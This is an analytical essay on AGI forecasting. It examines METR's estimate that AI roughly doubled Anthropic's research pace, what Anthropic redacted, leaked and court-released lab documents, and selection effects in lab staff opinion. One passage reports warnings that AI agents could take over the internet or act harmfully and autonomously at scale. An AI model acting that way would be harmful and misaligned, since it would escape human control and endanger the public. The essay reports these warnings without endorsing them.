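| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
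| Analysis that includes all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, using the redacted evidence too | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

A rate of 1.9 means Anthropic made almost two years of ordinary progress in one year. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and estimated the new trend at about 29 points a year, which implies that the old one was about 15.

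The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. The 1.1 to 2.9 range comes from changing the assumption about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, and METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. If a new model raises the score on a benchmark from 90% to 95%, the size of the improvement depends on how much harder the newly solved problems are than the rest. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so its newest models probably get many of their points from problems like these.

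METR had two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which could make the comparison with them misleading instead. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, raises nearly the opposite concern, that Anthropic may optimise heavily for its internal benchmarks, so that its models score higher on them than on Epoch AI's independent tests. Such tuning would exaggerate the acceleration only if it had increased since 2025.

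Someone who trusted only the published scores could reasonably estimate about 1.5. METR's estimate was higher, partly because of evidence it couldn't show.

### What the unreleased models add

Mowshowitz writes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue for a single jump at Mythos, with no change in the rate before or after it. This would matter a great deal for timelines. In an invented example, the old rate is 15 points a year. In one scenario, the rate doubles permanently in October 2025. In the other, the rate never changes, but one unusually good model adds an extra 7.5 points in April 2026.

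| Months after October 2025 | Points gained if the rate doubled | Points gained if there was one jump |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 15 |
| 9 | 22.5 | 18.75 |
| 12 | 30 | 22.5 |
| 24 | 60 | 37.5 |

The two scenarios look the same at six months. Only later models can distinguish them, and in October 2026 Anthropic hadn't released some of the latest models. METR could put these unreleased models on the same timeline as the public ones by using the date each became available to most employees.

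Mowshowitz thinks a single jump no longer explains the results once the internal models are included. METR also found a lasting change more plausible after adding them. Adding them raised the estimated acceleration only slightly, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to about 1.9. They were therefore useful mainly for showing that progress stayed fast after Mythos, and such evidence about the rate of progress should change a long forecast.

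dprkay found that the data in the graph still fit quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by a rate about 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the faster trend starts ten weeks later. dprkay's best guess is that METR is right about the present rate but that the acceleration was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026. That guess isn't very reassuring, because a rate that is still rising supports shorter timelines than one that doubled once and stayed there.

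There are also few models to fit, and each score is uncertain. In the example above, the scenarios differ by only 7.5 points after a year, while Epoch AI's range for GPT-5 alone spans about 12 points. dprkay says the apparent bend might just be noise that happens to match what people expected.

Another possibility is that Anthropic was unusually slow before October 2025, which METR lists among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration. nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI had a similar speed-up in 2024, which fits this explanation. If Anthropic was partly catching up, its recent pace is still real but is weaker evidence that AI has started a feedback loop.

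### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the overall pace has doubled, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. This is a little puzzling, because leaked information suggested that Mythos belonged to a new tier of models larger than Anthropic's Opus line. dprkay suggests that Mythos may have used about as much compute as the long-run trend predicts, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 used much less. The gap between Mythos and those models could then come partly from compute, even if Anthropic's compute had grown at its usual rate.

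Hiring is another possible cause of the speed-up. Of the eleven researchers METR quoted, one called it the biggest factor and another named it as one of the two biggest. Anthropic redacted all of a third researcher's favoured explanation except that it was a "non-AI factor". But AI could plausibly have helped too. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Anthropic's staff could see all the evidence and still had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

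*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further in the next year. This may be METR's most important finding for a forecast of that period. METR said AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon do so.

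### What Anthropic redacted

METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table listing what it had seen but couldn't discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing acceleration are also missing. The public can therefore partly check the AECI estimate but can hardly check the 80% figure or the finding about bottlenecks.

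Even the full evidence would not have settled everything. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together.

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the details were commercially sensitive. The chair of a House of Commons committee later asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied in a letter of December 4 that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not provide the unredacted report. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

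The stated reason is believable, since a rival could probably use good estimates of which methods were working. Outsiders usually can't tell such a reason from an excuse, but here some people outside Anthropic have seen the evidence and say it supports the conclusion. Still, there are only a few of them, they disagreed somewhat, and METR said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

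### Two versions of the August risk report

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private writing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, said that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97.

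The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at about this point. As Cotra describes it, the company reaches the threshold when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from extra compute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was warning investors in its stock-market filing that it might soon reach the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

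The public sentence in August was consistent with the private central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two, so a reader could easily have imagined 1.3. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative and said the public report understated the acceleration overall. Commercial secrecy doesn't explain the wording very well, since Anthropic let METR publish a figure of about two in November. For more than two months, insiders who read the private version had a better estimate than the public of the acceleration, which matters a lot for timelines.

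### How people changed their minds

According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In April, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" at Anthropic was very unlikely. Such an acceleration would mean that AI helped the company as much as if every technical employee worked four times as fast without it. He said he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe the acceleration was real.

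Forecasters at the AI Futures Project cite a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI was making research labour about 1.7 times as fast. By his rule of thumb, in which the pace of research grows with labour^0.55, this would make research about 1.3 times as fast. If AI has in fact made progress 1.8 times as fast, the same rule gives a labour speed-up of about 2.9 times. That is below four but much higher than Greenblatt's estimate, and better models since the spring may explain some of the difference from his figure.

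Greenblatt's range barely overlaps the low end of METR's plausible range, but it also overlaps the 1.1 to 2.9 range from the alternative analyses, so the published scores alone don't show that he was wrong. The surprise among METR's staff is stronger evidence that the private data was informative, since they saw everything METR was given and ended up at about two. However, they also had several months of new public models to learn from, so the private data can't explain their whole change of mind. Mowshowitz changed his own view only slightly and argues that outsiders should have expected the result.

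Cotra changed her view much more after reading the public version. She called it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years, and thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Her main argument was that if AI had doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than a factor of two.

She starts from the idea that capabilities grow through training compute and "compute multipliers", which are methods that get more out of the same compute. Suppose each normally provides half of the growth. If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, the multipliers must grow three times as fast to double the overall rate of growth. Finding multipliers takes labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour must become nine (3²) times as fast.

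In general, if overall progress becomes s times as fast, multipliers must grow 2s − 1 times as fast, and labour must speed up by (2s − 1)². The answer depends heavily on s:

| Overall pace of progress | Growth of compute multipliers | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

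Cotra allows for uncertainty in the size of the acceleration and in AI's share of it, and gets a range of about four to nine. She then raises her estimate to about ten, though very uncertainly, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and AI has to help more and more to sustain the new pace. She notes that this is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in informal Slack polls, but METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

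Cotra writes that if AI already speeds up labour tenfold and each new model increases the effect, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. This assumes that the acceleration keeps compounding, but METR has measured it over only one year, on tasks that a computer can grade. If the true acceleration is 1.4, researchers need to be only about three times faster, which is close to what Greenblatt's rule gives for METR's central estimate.

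## Internal documents made public by courts, leaks and filings

METR saw Anthropic's internal evidence at the company's invitation. Courts and leaks have exposed documents the labs never planned to share. These documents give some idea of whether insiders privately believe what they say publicly, and whether their private reasons were good.

Private writing isn't always candid, though. Most of these documents come from people who wanted money, chips or control of a company and had a reason to make AGI sound close.

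### OpenAI's emails to Elon Musk

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, paid for much of its early work and left its board in February 2018. His later lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman made many of the company's early emails public, and OpenAI published others in 2024 to defend itself. Habryka (2024) gathered both sets in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* and checked every email against the originals.

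Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, made the most detailed forecast in an email to co-founders Musk and Greg Brockman on July 12, 2017. He expected AI hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. He wrote that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment could use so much computing power that, with the right algorithm, there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He thought finding the algorithm would take another two to four years. On that schedule, AGI could have arrived between mid-2023 and mid-2025.

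He made shorter forecasts in the same email and in two other updates that summer:

| What Sutskever expected | By when | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bot that beats everyone at one-on-one Dota 2, a video game | Mid-July 2017, later mid-August | It beat a top professional in August 2017 |
| A complete solution to adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered to fool a model | End of August 2017 | Nobody has found one |
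| A physical robot hand that solves a Rubik's cube | September 2017 | October 2019 |
| Convincing chatbots | Mid-2020 | Arguably ChatGPT, in November 2022 |
| AI that consistently wins programming competitions | Mid-2020 | About 2025 |
| AI that proves a long-standing open theorem | Mid-2020 | By 2026 |
| Robotics "completely solved" | Mid-2020 | Not by then |

Sutskever's team could watch both the bot and the robot hand improve from week to week. His forecast was off by only about a month for the bot but by two years for the hand, which could already solve the cube in simulation when he made the forecast. Several of his three-year forecasts came true two to six years late, so they were still more accurate than a forecast of decades would have been.

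His reasons were partly right. He wrote in June 2017 that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly, and computing power turned out to matter a great deal. But he expected AGI to come from self-play, in which AI agents improve by competing with each other. Brockman called self-play a "credible path" in January 2018. The next big advance came instead from models that learned to predict text, although Sutskever had told Musk in 2016 that OpenAI was doing "pretty badly with language".

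In his January 2018 email, Brockman also told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI "can really happen in the next ≤10 years". That period ends in January 2028, so the claim can't be tested yet. He wrote it under the heading "Fundraising", about nine hours after Musk had warned that OpenAI was heading for certain failure against Google. The email is better evidence that potential donors found the claim persuasive than that Brockman had a good reason for it.

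Musk was much gloomier about OpenAI itself. On December 26, 2018, he put the chance that it would be relevant compared with DeepMind and Google at 0%, unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. Its resources did change when Microsoft invested $1 billion the following year, so his forecast was never really tested. Nine days before he made it, Altman had emailed him that OpenAI was making fast progress on language and hoped to generate short stories the next year. Altman mentioned this third, after Dota and robot hands. OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write short stories, in February 2019. Musk had the relevant private fact about two months early, but neither man seems to have known how much more it mattered than the rest of the email.

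### What the 2026 trial added

Musk's case went to trial in 2026, and the court released exhibits piece by piece. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists emails, photos and corporate documents, some from before the lab had a name. Its main findings are about who shaped the company. For example, Musk largely drafted OpenAI's mission, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the lab a sought-after supercomputer. The dispute was over whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, so neither side had much reason to present evidence about when AGI would arrive.

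Before the trial, Musk's lawyers had also obtained entries from Brockman's private journal. A diary should be unusually good evidence of sincerity because its author isn't trying to persuade anyone, but the public first read the parts that Musk's side had chosen. In *The truth Elon left out*, OpenAI accused him of cherry-picking. A court filing had described Musk as wanting OpenAI to stay "essentially philanthropic", and OpenAI compared this with a longer record of his 2017 remarks, in which he discussed turning the nonprofit into a corporation. OpenAI was also a party to the case, and it chose the longer excerpt.

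Selection affects the forecasts less directly. OpenAI published Sutskever's July 2017 email while arguing that it had needed a for-profit arm. In its timeline *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, OpenAI (2024) wrote that by early 2017 it had realised AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of compute. The company probably didn't choose the email for its accuracy, since it left in the mistaken forecast about robots. But the email helped OpenAI's case by describing AGI as near and expensive. An email that put AGI forty years away would not have helped, so the published emails may make the founders sound more confident of short timelines than they usually were.

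### Kevin Scott's warning to Microsoft

On June 12, 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, sent an email called "Thoughts on OpenAI" to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates. It became public almost five years later, in the US government's antitrust case against Google. Business Insider (2024) reported that Scott was "very, very worried" about Google's AI and thought Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML [machine learning] scale".

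Scott admitted that he had at first been "highly dismissive" of rivals' work, according to Quartz, but he had changed his mind. Part of his worry was that Microsoft's engineers had taken six months to reproduce BERT, a Google language model, because they lacked the infrastructure, as Moomoo's *Google's AI drive prompted Microsoft to invest in OpenAI* recounts. Outsiders could have read Google's published paper on BERT, but they couldn't have known how much trouble Microsoft was having reproducing the model.

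The email is good evidence of what Scott believed, because he was writing to his boss about his own mistake and Microsoft soon put $1 billion into OpenAI. But he was also arguing for a large investment, so he had some reason to make the gap sound alarming. Engadget's *Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy* notes that Nadella forwarded the message to the finance chief, Amy Hood, and that the public version is heavily redacted.

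Scott was right that scale would matter. He may have feared that Google's lead would last, but OpenAI released ChatGPT before Google had a comparable product. He made no forecast of AGI in the parts that became public, and someone could have agreed with his view of Microsoft's position and still expected AGI in 2060.

Gates received the same warning and was less impressed. Nadella later recalled him predicting that Microsoft would "burn this billion dollars", according to Andrews (2026) in *What the AI Insiders Knew (and When They Knew It)*. Andrews argues that insiders had no great secret, because published research was enough to act on and most of the industry ignored it. He is partly right, but he tells the story through people whose bets paid off. Sutskever took the public evidence as seriously as anyone in 2017, and it also led him to expect that robotics would be solved by 2020. Outsiders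 also had weaker evidence when Scott wrote his email than they did seven months later, when OpenAI published its scaling law in January 2020.

### A fundraising deck and a definition of AGI

In April 2023, TechCrunch obtained a pitch deck Anthropic had written for investors. In it, Anthropic said the companies that trained the best models of 2025–26 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. Anthropic planned a model called "Claude-Next", ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the day, and expected to spend $1 billion over the next 18 months, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic's $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI*.

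This claim was useful for raising money, because it implied that investors had to pay now or miss their chance. When a deck leaks, claims like this also get far more attention than its duller pages.

There is little sign so far of an uncatchable lead, and Amodei himself says American labs are still only months apart. But the claim of such a lead was about models after 2026, so its main test is still to come. Anthropic also greatly underestimated how much money it would need. It hoped to raise up to $5 billion over two years, but had raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

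Anthropic's leaders seem to have meant what they told investors in their 2023 deck. In Mowshowitz's reading of the company's 2026 stock-market filing, its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it says its business will lose to rivals if it can't. That plan is close to the one in the deck, but this time Anthropic could be sued for misleading investors.

Another problem is that the definition of "AGI" can change to suit a contract, as OpenAI's negotiations with investors show. In March 2018, Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis told him that Altman was considering a deal that would cap investors' returns at 50 times their money if OpenAI reached "some semblance of money-making AGI". In its charter the next month, OpenAI defined AGI by ability, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under a 2023 agreement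 with Microsoft, OpenAI would have reached AGI only when it had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology didn't extend to AGI, so Microsoft had good reason to want a definition that was hard to meet. The number therefore came from a negotiation, and it had no date attached. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

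The contract is little evidence for any timeline, but it's a good reason to ask what an insider means by "AGI". An AI that could do every researcher's job might count as AGI under the charter years before it earned anyone $100 billion. Price competition could keep profits low even if the AI were extremely capable.

### Anthropic's stock-market filing

Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it must file a registration statement, often called an S-1. If the statement contains an important falsehood or omission, people who bought the shares can sue, and the company can be liable even for an honest mistake. Nobody confirms the contents first, and the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that regulators have not judged whether the prospectus is accurate.

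Anthropic filed its first public version on October 26, 2026. A week later it added a warning that internal estimates and expectations for future models indicated "we may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI, roughly a doubling (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). METR's team finished its work at the company between the two versions and published its findings three days after the second. That work may have prompted the warning, although ordinary legal review could also explain it.

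Liability discourages companies from lying, but it also encourages them to warn about nearly everything, since investors rarely sue over a danger that never materialises. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. A vague statement in such a long list would mean little, but this one is more informative because it refers to a written threshold and says "imminently". It also agrees with the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, which put the acceleration at a factor of just under two.

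However, Anthropic wrote the threshold itself and clarified its definition of doubling in April. The company can also reach the threshold by *expecting* a doubling, so part of the warning is a forecast.

The statement could understate or overstate how far Anthropic had got. Cotra argued four days later that the company had already crossed the threshold. If she is right, "may" was too weak, and such wording can cause legal trouble. In 2021 a US appeals court let investors pursue a claim that Google's parent company had presented a security problem as hypothetical after finding a real one. But a sign that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is also a selling point. In mid-November the company and some existing shareholders were planning to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $60 billion, and some buyers would have read the warning as good news.

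The filing is a poorer guide to how dangerous Anthropic's leaders think AI is. Mowshowitz thinks they played the danger down to sound like a normal company. According to The State of AI, blunt wording would give hostile lawyers a document to quote, while mild wording would contradict what one of the company's own senior safety researchers had said in public. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei had warned in September that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. The filing gives no date for the matching risk, that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale". Lawyers would probably have removed the date even if Amodei was sure of it, though the difference could also mean that he exaggerates in speeches.

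Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. In 2017, Sutskever thought less than $10 billion of hardware, about 1% as much, could be enough for AGI. Commitments this large show that Anthropic's leaders really expect enormous demand for AI, though they could expect that without expecting AGI soon.

The accounts also suggest that those leaders recently underestimated Anthropic's growth, even with a full view of its sales, products and unreleased models. In the third quarter Anthropic paid $5.0 billion for compute on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. Had the company foreseen its needs, it would presumably have reserved more of that compute earlier.

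### Sincerity and accuracy

The best evidence that OpenAI's founders believed in AGI is an argument in which they risked losing their main backer. On September 20, 2017, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that his plan for the company could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They admitted they had kept quiet because they were afraid of losing him. Nine minutes later Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. People who thought of AGI only as a story for donors would have been unlikely to start that argument. In the same email, though, they confessed that the prospect of making money within two or three years had been driving their decisions, which is compatible with believing in AGI.

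Sincere people can still leave out some of their reasons. In January 2016, Sutskever told Musk and the other founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for now "for recruitment purposes". That March, Brockman wrote in a draft answer to a *Wired* fact checker that giving research away was best for the world in the short term but might not be later. An outsider who trusted this answer would have been right about what OpenAI intended to do, but would not have known that recruitment was one of the reasons.

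The emails give much less reason to think that insiders had good evidence about when AGI would arrive. On April 23, 2018, Zilis relayed from Altman that OpenAI's bot for full five-player Dota was doing better than expected. The sharp improvement was "apparently causing people internally to worry" that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. The account is secondhand, but it's a rare record of unreleased results shortening timelines inside a lab.

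The staff were right about the bot, which OpenAI announced two months later and which beat the world champions in April 2019. But their reason for expecting AGI sooner was weaker than it must have seemed. By December 2018 Altman was planning one last tournament before OpenAI declared that line of research complete, and the company's next big advances came from language models. Reinforcement learning became central again only with o1 in 2024, when OpenAI applied it to models that had first learned from text. An outsider who heard in 2018 that OpenAI's staff had seen something alarming would have heard the truth but learned very little about when AGI would come.

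## How hiring and departures shape opinion inside labs

In 2018, some OpenAI staff apparently began to expect AGI sooner because of results they had seen at work. But a lab's staff could have much shorter timelines than outsiders without having learned anything there, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join. This would be a selection effect, a pattern in a group's opinions that comes from who joined or left.

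### How a lab fills with believers

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, and 200 of them expect AGI within ten years. A new lab recruits 10% of these believers and 2% of everyone else. Believers then make up 20 of its 36 staff, or 56%, compared with 20% of the field, even though nobody has seen any private evidence or changed their mind.

The difference can build up over several stages:

| Stage | Believers | Others | Believers' share |
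|---|---|---|---|
| Work in the field | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Apply to the lab | 50 | 80 | 38% |
| Join the lab | 20 | 16 | 56% |
| Become senior staff | 6 | 2 | 75% |

Someone who thinks AGI is 50 years away has less reason to join a company that is trying to build it, and would probably expect its shares to be worth less. Recruiters may prefer candidates who share the company's aims, and staff may recommend friends who agree with them. Managers might also promote people who bet on ambitious projects, though there is little public evidence about promotion at the labs. If these things happen, the senior people who speak for a lab in public will have been selected for their opinions more strongly than the rest of its staff.

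An outsider could in principle correct for selection, but only by knowing how much more likely believers are to join, and nobody knows the real rates. Believers are outnumbered four to one in this field but are five times as likely to join the lab, so selection alone would make them 56% of the staff. If a survey found 80%, some people must have changed their minds after joining. But the share expected from selection would be 43% if believers were three times as likely to join, and 71% if they were ten times as likely.

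### Who leaves

Departures can push a lab's average opinion either way. Sceptics may leave because they get tired of working towards something that seems far off. The most alarmed people may leave because they think the company is reckless or want to speak freely. Some staff in Axios's November 2026 report wanted to stop training new models entirely, and people with that view may not stay long. Aschenbrenner had already left OpenAI when he published his essay.

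If people with extreme views on both sides leave, the average view may hardly change while the remaining staff agree more closely. Suppose 5 of the lab's 20 believers expect AGI within three years, and 6 of the 16 others think it is at least 30 years away. If 3 of the first group and 4 of the second leave, the believers' share of staff rises only from 56% to 59%, but the share with one of these extreme views falls from 31% to 14%. A visitor would find broad agreement and might conclude that the evidence inside the lab was compelling.

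### What surveys of insiders and outsiders show

There is no good public survey of frontier-lab staff's timelines. A good one would sample people at random from several labs, get answers from most of them, and ask outsiders the same questions. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 51 experts, including lab staff, for *New Survey*, but they asked about safety practices, not timelines.

The most direct comparison comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. Most of the current lab researchers saw a fairly clear path from gradual improvements to AI that automates AI research. The academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles.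 The former lab researchers had mixed views.

Lab participants said that "deep believers" often leave academia for the labs. One said that even colleagues who didn't believe in AGI discussed these scenarios at work, so the labs employ some sceptics. A former lab researcher thought learning explained a large part of the divide, because people inside had seen how fast AI improved and remembered older arguments against it that had turned out to be false.

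These interviews are decent evidence that selection happens, but not of how large it is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 agreed. They found ten of the 25 through professional contacts and participants' recommendations, partly through a training programme in AI safety. They asked what the path to automated research would look like, and someone who thinks the path is clear may still expect it to take a long time.

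Surveys of outsiders are much larger. Korzekwa and others surveyed 2,778 published researchers for AI Impacts in 2023, and the date for a 50% chance of AGI depended heavily on the wording. It was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. Comparing lab staff who answered one version with academics who answered the other would therefore reveal almost nothing about the labs.

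The researchers compared response rates across groups and found that most were similar. Selection could still have happened at an earlier stage. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field, since optimists are more likely to enter it. Published AI researchers are therefore a selected group too, though probably less strongly selected than lab staff.

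The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a panel of experts about once a month since mid-2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three rounds. The 339 experts included 76 people from the AI industry, along with computer scientists, economists and policy researchers. The four groups gave similar forecasts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between them (7.8%) were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The researchers took this as a reason to doubt the popular idea that AI company employees expect faster progress.

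That result probably applies better to the AI industry in general than to the frontier labs. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chipmaker Nvidia. If those 20 gave some outcome a 50% chance on average and the other 56 gave it 20%, the industry average would be 28%, so averaging would shrink a 30-point gap to 8 points.

People at top AI labs were also less willing to take part, making up 18% of the experts invited but only 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues gave these respondents extra weight to compensate, which hardly changed the overall results. But weighting corrects for the missing lab staff only if those who responded think like those who didn't. Someone who expects AGI in two years might well have declined to join a panel planned to run for at least three.

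*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's first AGI dates, given in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that could beat a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it did, the median expert gave a median date of 2050 and a 25% chance by 2039, which implies an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a median date of 2047. These dates are far later than lab leaders' dates, but the expert figures combine lab staff with other experts.

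*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. It surveyed 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy professionals, 69 economists and 38 superforecasters between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. Every group thought this scenario was the least likely. The middle half of economists gave it a probability of 7% to 20%, and the middle half of AI experts gave it 5% to 20%.

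The survey's main results combine the industry and policy groups as "AI experts", which could hide a difference between them. The rapid scenario also requires very capable robots, so someone could expect AI to do all office work by 2030 and still give the scenario a low probability. The survey took eight hours on average and paid experts $100 an hour, so it probably attracted few senior researchers at frontier labs.

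A survey with a different recruitment method shows how easily selection can produce short timelines. The website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people around the end of 2024, mostly through posts on X and its newsletter about fast AI progress. According to Epoch AI, half of them expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. That is 17 years earlier than the AI Impacts date for a similar milestone. Some of the difference may come from the year or so between the surveys, but the respondents certainly didn't all have access to a lab's secrets.

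### Selection may have favoured good judgment

A lab employee could accept all of this and still reply that the labs selected the right people. Many early staff joined because they believed that larger models trained with more computing power would keep getting better. Most of the field doubted this, but the early staff turned out to be right about much of it. If belief in scaling was a sign of good judgment, a lab that hired believers also hired good forecasters, and its staff's opinions deserve extra weight.

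In another example with invented numbers, 100 of a field's 1,000 researchers in 2019 are unusually good at judging where AI is going. Of these, 80% believe in scaling, compared with 15% of the other 900. That makes 215 believers, of whom 80, or 37%, are good judges. A lab that hires only believers gets nearly four times the field's share of good judges without trying to identify them.

However, most of the believers in this example are not especially good judges. Someone enthusiastic about every new technology would also have been right about scaling. To tell good judges from enthusiasts, one would have to check whether early staff also foresaw where progress would be slow. Sutskever, for example, was right about computing power but expected robotics to be solved by 2020.

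The effect also weakens as a belief becomes popular. By 2026 anyone could see that scaling had worked. If 95% of the good judges and 70% of the others now believe in scaling, only 13% of believers are good judges, which is barely higher than the share in the whole field. The argument is therefore much stronger for people who joined a lab in 2019 than for people who joined after ChatGPT.

Someone who was right that scaling would bring large gains could still be wrong that it will lead to AGI soon. In 2025 Digital Journal reported that over three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. Some of them have probably changed their minds since, because outside experts have also been too cautious. Murphy and colleagues note that in a 2022 survey,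 conducted before ChatGPT, both AI experts and superforecasters significantly underestimated AI progress by 2025.

If the reply is right, early lab staff deserve attention mainly for how they interpret the evidence, not for secrets they have seen. Outsiders could then get much of the benefit from their public arguments, and former employees without current access would also be worth hearing.

### A before-and-after test

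To separate selection from learning, researchers could record people's forecasts before they join a lab and ask the same question a year later. They would also need to follow people who never joined. The results might look like this:

| Average probability of AGI by the end of 2036 | Before | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who joined a frontier lab | 45% | 57% | 12 points |
| People who stayed outside | 20% | 26% | 6 points |

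After a year the two groups are 31 points apart, but 25 of those points were there before anyone started work, so they come from selection. Public news presumably raised both groups by 6 points. Only the remaining 6 points of the gap come from something that happened to people after they joined.

Without the outsiders, the whole 12-point rise would look like an effect of the job. That misreading is a serious risk because outsiders' forecasts have been changing quickly. The AI Impacts survey's date for machines that outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of five groups of forecasters, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years.

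The best comparison would be with people who turned down an offer from a lab. They probably started with opinions closer to those of the people who joined, which matters because people who already expect AGI soon may react more strongly to the same news. Researchers should collect the first forecast before anyone applies and keep it from employers, so that candidates have no reason to give the answer they think a lab wants.

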